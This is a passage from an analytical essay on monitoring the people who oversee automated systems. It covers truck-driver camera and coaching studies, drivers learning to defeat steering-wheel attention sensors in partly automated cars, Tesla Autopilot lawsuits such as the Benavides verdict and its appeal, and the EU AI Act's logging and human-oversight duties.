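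Ordinary measures of performance, such as accuracy and speed, can also miss what matters most about an overseer, which is whether they prevent harm. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 outputs a reviewer checks are harmful. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5 per cent of the time, and one who catches all five without any false alarms is right 100 per cent of the time. A study that measured only accuracy would show almost no difference between them, although only the second prevented any harm.

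The tendency to neglect unmeasured work probably carries over to AI oversight. Siegel and colleagues cite research by Stanton and Julian in which employees concentrated on the monitored parts of their work and disregarded the rest. A log that records how quickly reviewers respond but not what they miss gives them a reason to respond quickly. Reviewers may also report fewer near misses, because reporting them is often outside their formal duties and easy to skip without anyone knowing. The coin experiment suggests that people who feel distrusted cut back on this kind of effort first, although the experiment did not involve reporting near misses.

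Monitoring is also likely to stress people who oversee AI, since field studies found stress among monitored workers in ordinary jobs. To justify that stress, an employer would need evidence that monitoring its overseers reduces harms.

That evidence is hard to collect when errors are rare. If monitoring raised reviewers' catch rate from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers would need almost 400 errors in each of two groups, one monitored and one not, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If 5 in every 1,000 outputs were wrong, each group would have to check nearly 80,000 outputs. Planting enough errors to make 1 output in 20 wrong would reduce this to about 8,000, but reviewers who encounter errors that often are more likely to stay alert for them.

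## Field studies of cameras and alerts that watch drivers

Very few studies of monitored workers test coaching, but some truck fleets have tested it. They recorded drivers at work, coached some of them with the recordings and measured what changed. Most of these drivers used ordinary vehicles. Studies of partially automated cars show what happens when a car repeatedly checks whether the driver overseeing it is paying attention.

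### Coaching drivers with their own videos

The strongest fleet study comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research agency. In *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016) followed 315 vehicles at 20 sites for about two years. The vehicles belonged to two companies, one that sent technicians to oil and gas operations in pickup trucks and another that delivered goods to convenience stores.

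Each vehicle had one camera facing the road and one facing the driver. Hard braking, swerving or a sudden jolt made the device save 30 seconds of video, half of it from before the event. The researchers tested two kinds of feedback. A light near the mirror flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre, and supervisors coached drivers in private while watching the drivers' videos with them. Supervisors were supposed to do this every week with anyone who had a serious event.

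All the sites began with a baseline period without individual feedback. Some then had the lights alone, followed by lights and coaching together, while others had these two phases in the opposite order. A control group had neither lights nor coaching. Bell and colleagues assigned the 13 oil and gas sites at random, but the seven delivery sites were not randomly assigned, so the coached delivery sites may have had keener managers.

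For the study, the company that supplied the cameras recorded events at a fixed, more sensitive setting and picked one at random per vehicle per day. The researchers used these clips instead of the videos that supervisors used for coaching, because the company normally makes the cameras more sensitive as drivers learn to "drive softer", which keeps up the supply of videos but makes periods hard to compare. The company's reviewers checked each clip for about 60 behaviours and scored it from 0 to 4. A score of 3 or 4 could mean texting, or several lesser faults at once. The researchers discarded 16 per cent of the clips because something blocked a camera's view, and analysed the remaining 59,718.

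| Share of clips scored 3 or 4 | Sites with coaching | Control sites |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Coaching and lights (control: no individual feedback) | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| After feedback ended | 4.8% | 10.6% |

Bell and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of risky driving are the number of clips that show it divided by the number that don't. At the coached sites, the odds fell from 0.117 at baseline (628 to 5,353) to 0.064 during coaching (1,024 to 16,035), which is 54.4 per cent of the starting level. At the control sites, they fell to 75.7 per cent of the starting level. Dividing 0.544 by 0.757 gives an odds ratio of 0.72, so the odds at the coached sites were 28 per cent lower than if they had followed the control sites' trend.

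The published odds ratio of 0.52 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82) comes from a statistical model that keeps the groups of sites separate and accounts for repeated clips from the same vehicle. Both methods show a benefit, but its size depends on the method. Coaching with lights also did better than lights alone (odds ratio 0.61, interval 0.43 to 0.86).

Drivers who had only the lights did not differ significantly from the control group (0.86, from 0.51 to 1.43). The interval is wide enough to include a large benefit, so NIOSH's *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems*, a guide for employers, goes too far in describing this as no decline in risky driving. Many of the behaviours that reviewers scored, such as texting, also don't trigger the light unless the driver brakes or swerves.

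The control group is especially useful for separating protection from blame because its vehicles had the same cameras, but supervisors did not use the recordings to coach anyone. Risky driving still fell by about a fifth, perhaps because of the cameras or because every site displayed a weekly graph of its drivers' combined safety record. At the coached sites it fell by more than two-fifths, and the extra improvement came from what people did with the recordings. The effect of recording alone is unknown because every site in the study had cameras.

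The study also cannot show why coaching worked. Supervisors logged a session with 88 per cent of the drivers who had a serious event, but the researchers did not know what the supervisors said or whether unsafe drivers faced punishment. Drivers might have learned from watching themselves roll through a stop sign, or they might have worried about losing their jobs. The improvement lasted for about three months after the feedback ended (0.27, from 0.12 to 0.60), which suggests that drivers had formed new habits, but the cameras were still in the cab, so drivers could also have still feared for their jobs.

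The share of clips showing someone without a seatbelt fell from 21.3 to 14.2 per cent at the coached sites, while it rose from 31.2 to 40.1 per cent at the control sites. After coaching ended, the difference was no longer statistically clear, mostly because the control sites improved to 25.3 per cent while the coached sites barely changed, at 14.9 per cent. Getting people to wear seatbelts still counts as protective oversight because it makes injuries less severe, even though it doesn't prevent crashes.

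### A larger improvement at the company that barely coached

An earlier study shows that a camera's own record can easily exaggerate its success. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech wrote *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010) for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US trucking regulator. They fitted cameras at two companies. Carrier A hauled goods over long distances, and Carrier B delivered drinks and paper goods locally. After four weeks of recording without feedback, both companies had 13 weeks of warning lights and coaching.

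Recorded risky events fell by 38.1 per cent at Carrier A, from 1.9 to 1.2 per 10,000 miles, and by 52.2 per cent at Carrier B, from 4.0 to 1.9. Neither company had a control group, so a change in weather, routes or workload could explain part of the fall. The reported results match a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement, and neither fall would have been statistically significant in the more usual two-sided test.

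Carrier B had the larger fall even though its managers hardly followed the coaching programme. Of the 14 drivers there who answered a questionnaire after a session, only 1 had watched the video with a manager, compared with 8 of 10 at Carrier A. Carrier B's managers mostly sent messages to all their drivers, such as a reminder to wear seatbelts. Its drivers also blocked the driver-facing camera 278 times, while Carrier A had 10 such incidents. All but two of those at Carrier B came after the feedback began.

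In Hickman and Hanowski's report, recorded unbelted driving at Carrier B fell from about 3.0 to 0.5 events per 10,000 miles, a larger drop than the overall improvement, while following too closely rose from 0.3 to 0.7. A likely explanation is that drivers can hide an unfastened seatbelt by covering the inward camera, but the outward camera still records the distance to the vehicle ahead. Some drivers probably did buckle up after the reminders, but others may just have blocked the camera.

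At Carrier A, the rate of following too closely stayed at about 0.7 events per 10,000 miles, so coaching did not improve that either. But its drivers cooperated, which Hickman and Hanowski attribute partly to trust. Carrier A's safety managers had worked there for nearly 19 years on average, compared with about two at Carrier B. An employer that wants a truthful record may need its workers' goodwill, because workers can often find a way to spoil the record.

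### Coaching within a week

Virginia Tech later followed seven fleets, with 354 drivers and 3.8 million miles of driving, to study coaching over a longer period. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022), which reports a conference talk by Susan Soccolich, coaching worked better when it took place within a week of the event, and sporadic coaching was less effective. One possible reason is that a driver who sees a video three weeks later may not remember the drive, but managers who coach promptly may also run safer fleets in other ways.

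The researchers recorded normal driving for a month, provided monitoring and coaching for nine months, then withdrew the system and followed the fleets for two more months. Heavy Duty Trucking gives results for two fleets. While the system was in use, serious events fell by 64 per cent in one fleet and 37 per cent in the other. After it was withdrawn, they were down by 73 and 69 per cent, presumably compared with the first month.

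Removing a safety system is unlikely to make drivers safer. Drivers may have kept improving as they practised better habits, or something else may have changed, such as the season. The article mentions no control group and gives no figures for the other five fleets, although it reports that safety improved in most cases. Still, these results and the lasting effect at Bell and colleagues' coached sites are encouraging. If drivers improve for good after a few months of coaching, a fleet might be able to protect them without recording them indefinitely.

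### Fewer risky events, but how many fewer crashes?

These results all measure risky behaviour, and a fall in risky behaviour does not prove that crashes fell. The camera supplier in the NIOSH study refused to score the severity of collisions because of concerns about liability, so Bell and colleagues left collisions out of their analysis. The supplier in Hickman and Hanowski's study also refused to score collisions, citing its clients' liability. Hickman and Hanowski's analysis of severe events covered only videos with a score above 3, so crashes did not count as severe.

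The suppliers presumably worried that a crash video with a damning score could help someone sue the fleet. This was a reasonable commercial fear, but it kept researchers testing a safety device from properly studying the harm it was supposed to prevent. The problem resembles that of the pharmacist who hides a near miss to avoid a reprimand, except that here the record existed and the prospect of blame limited what anyone could learn from it.

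Hickman and Hanowski counted 3 collisions in about 454,000 miles before the feedback began and 4 in about 1.79 million miles afterwards, a fall from 6.6 to 2.2 per million miles. A difference at least this favourable would occur about 15 per cent of the time even if the feedback had no effect. The two carriers drove 2.2 million miles in total. If a fleet normally has three collisions per million miles, researchers would need roughly 16 million miles with coaching and another 16 million without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall by half.

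*Predicting damage incidents, fines, and fuel consumption from truck driver data* (Driessen et al., 2023) cites an analysis of more than 130,000 trips by 503 drivers, in which speeding and frequent harsh braking predicted a driver's accident rate. A fleet that gets its drivers to slow down has probably made them safer. But the link between these behaviours and crashes could weaken once drivers know what the device measures. A driver who learns to brake gently but still uses a phone will trigger fewer recordings without being much safer.

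*Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's Advanced System Testing* (2016) examined a system without video that warned truck drivers about speeding and unfastened seatbelts. In the first two weeks of feedback, speeding violations fell by 37 per cent and seatbelt violations by 56 per cent. The rate of safety-critical events, which include crashes, near-crashes and drifting out of a lane, did not fall. The device recorded a violation only if the driver failed to correct the problem in time, so drivers could sometimes speed briefly, slow down when warned and avoid a recorded violation.

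Bell and colleagues describe a small pilot in which crash costs for 37 commercial vehicles fell by 86 per cent between the three years before monitoring and coaching and the three years after. The pilot had no control group and did not report whether the vehicles drove fewer miles. A single very expensive crash in the earlier period could also account for much of the fall. NIOSH still says there is limited scientific evidence about which systems and practices reduce crashes.

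### How Tesla drivers learned to satisfy the steering wheel

Drivers of partly automated cars are similarly tempted to satisfy the sensor. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to volunteers for a month to see how the drivers adapted. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation and who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot.

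At the time, Autopilot used a sensor in the steering wheel to judge whether the driver was holding it. The sensor responded to turning force, so resting a hand on the wheel was not always enough. When it detected no force for a while, a message and a flashing blue light appeared on the central screen. If the driver did not respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the car sounded an alarm. As a last resort, it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The driver could stop the warnings before then by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it.

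The volunteers received 3,858 warnings over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. Within weeks they were letting far fewer of them escalate:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Cameras that the researchers had installed in the cars showed drivers becoming less attentive in the seconds around a first-stage reminder, although the escalated warnings alone suggested that drivers had become much more attentive. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of time in those seconds with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Time spent on other activities, such as using a phone or eating, rose by 9 points, as did time spent looking away from both the road and the screen. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a warning stopped.

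The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did anything unpleasant. They could read a message, nudge the wheel when the blue light flashed, and go back to reading. In 126 cases, they moved the wheel with a knee or another body part. The nudge let Autopilot detect that someone was there, but not where that person was looking.

The sensor also triggered reminders for drivers who were obeying the rules. In about half of the first-stage reminders for which the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. Drivers looked at the road, windows or mirrors 77 per cent of the time just before a reminder and 56 per cent during it, because many turned to the screen where the message appeared. The reminder could therefore distract a driver who was already holding the wheel and watching the road.

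The threat of losing Autopilot seems to have influenced behaviour. Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts. One of them had 12, and responded faster as the month went on. Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter prolonged misuse, which supports the view that a penalty can make an overseer more careful. But the drivers learned to avoid lockouts, which brief inattention did not cause.

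It is unclear whether the new pattern was more dangerous. Long lapses are riskier than short ones, so replacing a few long lapses with many short ones could reduce the danger. But IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) notes that short lapses could become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use. The study covered only the time around warnings and did not measure crashes. About a third of the first-stage reminders lacked usable data on where the driver was looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

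### More distraction in a Volvo

In a companion study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) gave 29 volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation system. The volunteers were more likely to use a phone, eat, groom themselves or take both hands off the wheel when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually.

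The volunteers drove in three groups over three years, during which Volvo updated the software. In the two earlier groups, drivers became more distracted in the second half of the month, as one would expect from automation complacency. The last group had improved attention reminders, but its drivers were still distracted for more than 30 per cent of their time using Pilot Assist throughout the month. This does not prove that the new reminders failed, because the researchers had recruited this group from people who drove a lot on highways, where the system works best and drivers may feel safest looking away. People may also switch on automation when they want to do something else.

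These were early systems. The Volvo was a 2017 model, and the Teslas ran software from 2021 and 2022 that did not use the cabin camera to monitor the driver. Newer systems, including Ford's BlueCruise, track the driver's eyes instead, so drivers can no longer avoid alerts by nudging the wheel with a knee. A camera is better suited to the task because it measures something closer to what the driver is supposed to do. But drivers could also learn the timing of its alerts if they can look away for several seconds before getting one. Mueller and colleagues also note that no car on the market can detect what a driver is thinking.

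Mueller and colleagues suggest that a car could respond to a driver's whole pattern of behaviour, for example by warning sooner and escalating faster after several reminders in a short time. This would make it harder to alternate between a phone and a quick nudge. It would also irritate attentive drivers if the sensor kept misjudging them, so the sensor's accuracy would matter even more.

### Recordings that clear drivers and recordings that count against them

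Drivers have their own reason to want cameras, since video can clear them of blame for a crash. Suppose a car cuts in front of a truck and brakes, the truck hits it, and the car's driver claims that the trucker was looking at a phone. Video of the road and the cab would show the car cutting in and the trucker watching the road. Without it, the trucker might lose their job over a crash they could not have avoided. In Hickman and Hanowski's study, drivers suggested adding cameras to the sides of their trucks to record their encounters with passenger cars.

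Using a recording to clear a driver is a form of blame assignment that helps the driver, but it does not prevent the crash. Much of the benefit also comes from the road-facing camera, so a fleet could give its drivers much of this protection without filming them. Footage from the driver-facing camera can prove that the driver was attentive, but it can also show a glance at the radio just before a crash that nobody could have prevented, which the other side could use against the driver.

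The fleet usually controls the footage, too. In the first four weeks of Hickman and Hanowski's study, managers had no access to the recordings unless there was a crash. During that time, the recordings could help establish fault, but they could not help managers correct dangerous habits. The same would be true at any employer that watched its videos only after crashes.

Drivers' opinions of the system seem to have depended on how managers used it. At Carrier A, where managers reviewed videos with their drivers, drivers rated the system 7.4 out of 9 on average. The delivery drivers at Carrier B gave it 5.9 and described their coaching sessions as moderately negative. Only 22 drivers across the two companies answered the final questionnaire, so the difference may not be reliable. All four managers who responded would recommend the system. Privacy was one of the drivers' main complaints. Long-haul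 drivers sleep in their trucks, and although they could cover the camera at night, the device could still record sound.

A recording can also make a good driver look bad. NIOSH advises employers to look at a worker's overall pattern of driving, because a single hard stop may have been the safest response to a hazard. A driver who brakes sharply to avoid a child will trigger the camera, while one who never notices the child might not. Someone who watches the video can see why the driver braked, which a monthly count of hard stops doesn't show. The warning device in the FMCSA test without video was accurate about speeding only 86 per cent of the time. A fleet that disciplined drivers based on software scores, without checking them, would punish some drivers for the software's mistakes.

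Monitoring data can also reveal risks created by the employer. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reports that monitoring devices in a Virginia Tech study showed oil and gas workers driving an average of 147.5 miles to each well site. This added almost three hours to an average working day of 12.5 hours, and most of the workers were scheduled to work seven days in a row. If a camera recorded one of them nodding off, shortening the shift or providing a bed near the site would do more to prevent a crash than coaching the worker about fatigue. The company would already have the data to justify either change.

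## How courts and laws use the record of a watched driver or overseer

A company can also use monitoring data to defend itself in court. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, describes a meeting at which Musk proposed this. Musk was convinced that bad drivers, not bad software, caused most crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, and he suggested proving it with recordings from the car's driver-facing camera. Electrek's *Musk wanted to use Tesla cameras to spy on drivers* recounts that an employee objected that Tesla's lawyers had advised against linking this footage to a particular car, even after a crash. Musk then suggested a pop-up message telling drivers that Tesla would collect data if they crashed while using Full Self-Driving, its more advanced system. The employee thought this would be acceptable if customers knew about it.

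The account is evidence of what Musk wanted, but it doesn't show that Tesla did it. When Electrek's article appeared in September 2023, Tesla was telling owners that footage stayed in the car unless they agreed to share it, and that shared footage did not include the car's identification number. Electrek had not seen Tesla openly use the footage to defend itself in a lawsuit or investigation. Two prominent lawsuits since then could not show whether that had changed, because one concerned a 2019 crash, two years before Tesla switched on its cabin cameras, and the other a 2014 car, built before Tesla began fitting them.

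Musk had some reason to want the evidence, because news reports often link a crash to Autopilot before anyone knows whether it was on. Electrek notes that investigators have often cleared the system after reading the car's logs.

### Two verdicts for Tesla

In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected Justine Hsu's claim against Tesla. Her Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street with Autopilot on, and Tesla argued that its manual warned drivers not to use the system on city streets. That October, another California jury cleared Tesla over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. Three of the twelve jurors in Lee's case disagreed with the verdict, although Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the jury as having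 had no trouble reaching its decision.

According to Marquette University Law School, Tesla's strategy in such cases has been to blame the driver. With partial automation, a carmaker can make this argument after almost any crash, because the driver was supposed to correct the car's mistake. A jury that considers only the driver's failure will not ask whether the carmaker could have done more to keep the driver attentive.

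### What the jury heard about George McGee

A jury in Miami did consider that question. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla. In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla.

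McGee's car kept a log of its warnings to him. Like the Teslas in the IIHS study, it measured attention by the force on the steering wheel. If McGee ignored three warnings, he received a "strikeout", which turned Autopilot off for the rest of the drive. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, or about one for every 100-mile commute. But a new drive began as soon as he pulled over, shifted into park and shifted back into drive. He had Autopilot back after two and a half minutes on average, so the 23 strikeouts left him without it for only about an hour in total. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have given him another.

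This log supported both Tesla's argument that McGee was a reckless driver who ignored warnings and the plaintiffs' argument that Tesla had recorded a dangerous habit and done little about it. According to the court's order, Tesla neither gave McGee more training nor significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, argued that a one-week suspension of Autopilot after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla replied that earlier suspensions would have changed the timing of later ones, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off on the day of the crash. Judge Beth Bloom let the jury hear Moore's opinion. She reasoned that McGee would either have paid more attention to avoid a suspension or have kept losing Autopilot. She also pointed out that Tesla had since adopted week-long suspensions.

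Moore's argument is weaker on what McGee would have done without Autopilot. Moore accepted that McGee might still have been distracted by his phone, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in cars without the system. Longer suspensions might also have taught McGee to do just what the steering wheel sensor required, as the drivers in the IIHS study did. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee was in control of the car because the sensor had detected his hands on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. But the sensor could not detect that he was also looking for his phone.

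The plaintiffs argued that a camera watching the driver would have been better. Tesla replied that only four cars on the market used one at the time. Under Florida law, jurors must judge a product by the technology available when the company made it, which protects carmakers from being judged in hindsight. But extending the suspension would not have required a camera or any other new sensor.

### Warnings, roads and missing data

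Tesla's manual said that Autopilot's steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with a junction at the end. The car could evidently distinguish this road from a highway, because it limited Autopilot's speed there to 45 mph until McGee pressed the accelerator. An expert told jurors that Autopilot was defective because Tesla had not restricted it to suitable roads, Law360 reported.

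Tesla responded that more than 70 models in 2019 had driver-assistance systems and only one, the Cadillac CT6, restricted where drivers could use them. Tesla considered the Cadillac a different kind of product because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Industry guidance also left the choice of road to the driver. This defence is strong if a company only has to match its competitors, but weaker if the question is whether a written warning was enough when Tesla could have built the restriction into the car.

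About 66 seconds before the crash, McGee got a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. The car gave no further alert until Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, or about 150 feet away at 62 mph. Between the two alerts, the car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed, if he had been watching the road.

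Tesla explained that the car had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and could not brake or steer. It argued that making cars brake for objects outside their lane would have caused false alarms, which can cause crashes and lead drivers to ignore warnings. That trade-off is real, but it also means that the car recorded the danger for Tesla's engineers and could not use the information to help the people in front of it.

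After the crash, Tesla controlled much of the evidence. It told the plaintiffs that some of the crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher later retrieved it, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. After the trial, Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had used this to suggest a cover-up, even though Judge Bloom had earlier found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case. But in October 2025, she sanctioned Tesla for what she called "willful" and "deliberate" violations. If a company can withhold the record of a crash, drivers and victims cannot rely on that record to show the company's part in it.

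Some of the evidence concerned Tesla's conduct before McGee bought his car. Tesla admitted knowing of eight other crashes in which an inattentive driver was using its steering feature. Bloom allowed the jury to consider them only as evidence of what Tesla knew, not as proof of a defect. A Tesla engineer also testified that the company had not documented safety statistics for Autopilot in its early years, according to Law360. None of this was in the log of McGee's warnings. Without this evidence, the jury would have learned much more about the driver's failures than about the company's.

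Jurors also heard Musk's statements about Autopilot, including a prediction, made two days before the crash, that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. McGee had not heard these statements. He testified that he knew he was responsible for driving but expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Bloom had dismissed a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation before the trial because, according to the defence law firm WSHB, Tesla owed the plaintiffs no direct duty that could support it.

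### How fault became money

The jury valued the losses at about $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and the rest for the Benavides family. Under comparative fault, Tesla owed 33 per cent of each amount. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* puts Tesla's share at $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, a total of $42.6 million.

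McGee's share was the other 67 per cent, about $86.4 million. The plaintiffs had already settled with him for an undisclosed sum, and Florida law generally does not make one party pay another's share. If McGee paid less than $86.4 million, which is likely for a private driver, the plaintiffs lose the difference. Assigning more of the fault to an individual overseer can therefore leave victims with less money for the same losses.

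McGee's share was larger than expected from the mock jurors' ratings of human supervisors, perhaps because he had also been speeding. Tesla's share was close to the 30 per cent in the earlier model of a firm's incentives, where the firm saved money by keeping a weak overseer. Compensation alone might therefore have given Tesla too little reason to improve its monitoring.

But the jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. That raised Tesla's total to $242.6 million, nearly twice the value the jury put on all the losses. The appeal will largely determine whether Tesla pays much less than that value or much more.

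| Possible result of the appeal | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times compensation | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| Punitive damages capped at the amount of compensation | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |
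| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Autoblog reports that Tesla rejected an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. Ignoring interest and legal costs, rejecting the offer will have saved Tesla money only if the appeal court removes all or almost all of the punitive damages, substantially reduces the compensation, or clears Tesla.

### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting the company. According to Electrek, they want the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If it upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to remove the punitive damages or at least limit them to three times the compensation.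 The appeal was pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, argues that the verdict will discourage safety improvements. It contends that Tesla added one safety technology and the jury punished it for leaving out three more: restrictions on where Autopilot works, a camera to monitor the driver, and braking for hazards outside the lane. A carmaker that offered no driver assistance would have avoided the claim. This is a reasonable concern, especially about braking, since Tesla says no car on the market could have prevented the crash. But Autopilot also took over part of the driving, which may have made McGee more willing to look away, and a company that gives drivers a new reason for inattention should expect questions about how it handles that inattention.

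The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, focuses on the punitive damages. It notes that the trial was about strict liability, which does not require the plaintiffs to prove that Tesla was careless, whereas punitive damages in Florida require intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It also argues that a manufacturer should not face punitive damages if it followed industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or sold a product to someone who was mainly responsible for the injury.

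The last of these conditions would rule out punitive damages if a jury found the driver mainly responsible for the crash, as juries can often do when a car is partially automated. A carmaker would then gain protection simply by having a human in the loop, however poorly its system kept that person attentive. The foundation's other two conditions at least depend on what the company did.

Tesla's strongest precedent is *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeal court refused in 2025 to allow a claim for punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. That claim also involved steering-wheel monitoring and the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Before the trial, Bloom had found that case different because she saw no evidence in it that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them. Tesla argues that the evidence in the two cases was practically the same. The dispute makes records of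 what a company knew more important, because they could show whether it made a design mistake or acted in a way that deserves punishment.

Lawmakers may also change the rules. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, though Electrek notes that its sponsor can file it again.

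### Claims that end without a verdict

Three verdicts are too few to show how juries usually treat partial automation, and they are not a random sample. Lawsuits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement, as Fortune (2025) reported when the Benavides trial began, and WYSU (2025), a public radio station in Ohio, reported that few had gone to trial. A company has more reason to settle a claim it expects to lose, so its record at trial may look better than it would if every claim went to a jury.

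Tesla settled one such claim on confidential terms in September 2026. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck on a California freeway at 70 mph. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that data from the car showed Autopilot had been engaged roughly 12 minutes before the crash. The lawsuit blamed Tesla's advertising for making him think the car would drive itself, while Tesla argued that he had ignored warnings in the manual and the car. Before the settlement, the judge ruled that the name "Autopilot" was plausibly misleading and cleared the way for a jury trial.

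Just before trial, Tesla also settled with the family of a driver named Huang, who died while playing a game on his phone. Confidential settlements can compensate families without years of appeals and still give a company a financial reason to improve its cars, but they keep the amount secret and can keep much of the evidence from the public. Other drivers may never learn what was in the logs, and researchers cannot calculate how often companies pay for crashes that they blame on the driver.

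### When the state prosecutes the driver

A criminal court does not divide guilt by percentages. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit another car, killing the two people in it. California prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. These were probably the first felony charges in the United States against a driver for a fatal crash involving a widely used partial automation system.

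At a hearing in 2022, a Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel. Crash data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the collision. As in McGee's case, the record of a hand on the wheel did not show whether the driver was paying attention. The lack of braking was better evidence on that point, since the freeway had ended and the traffic light was red.

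Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation. A full trial might have examined how much Autopilot's design contributed to the crash, but his plea meant there wasn't one. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the safety driver who was supposed to supervise it pleaded guilty to endangerment, so that case didn't go to a full trial either. Relatives of the people killed in Gardena could still sue Tesla, but the criminal case dealt only with the driver.

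Prosecution may make other drivers more careful, and it would be odd to excuse someone who let a car run a red light at 74 mph. But one or two cases are too few to tell how much prosecution deters inattention. Prosecution also gives carmakers no direct reason to change anything, because the state's case and the sentence both concern the driver.

### Europe's rules on logs and overseers

Lawmakers can decide in advance what a record must contain and who must act on it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this for "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, lending and medicine.

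Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or bank, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

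The Act places these duties on the companies in control rather than on the individual overseer. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher if the company is large. The duties would also help an overseer who was blamed. If a bank's log showed that a loan officer had approved a discriminatory recommendation, the officer could ask whether the bank had provided the training and authority that Article 26 requires.

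The EU AI Act does not decide who compensates a victim. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025. For systems that recognise people remotely, for example from their faces, Article 12 of the Act requires the log to identify the staff who verified a match. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The second check may prevent a wrongful arrest, and the names make it easier to discipline the staff if the check fails. Article 12 does not specifically require the log to record how many matches an hour their manager expected them to check.

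These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, no one will be able to tell for some time whether the required logs prevent harm. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle safety rules.

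### Product liability when the company holds the evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm from products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, as it was in the Benavides trial.

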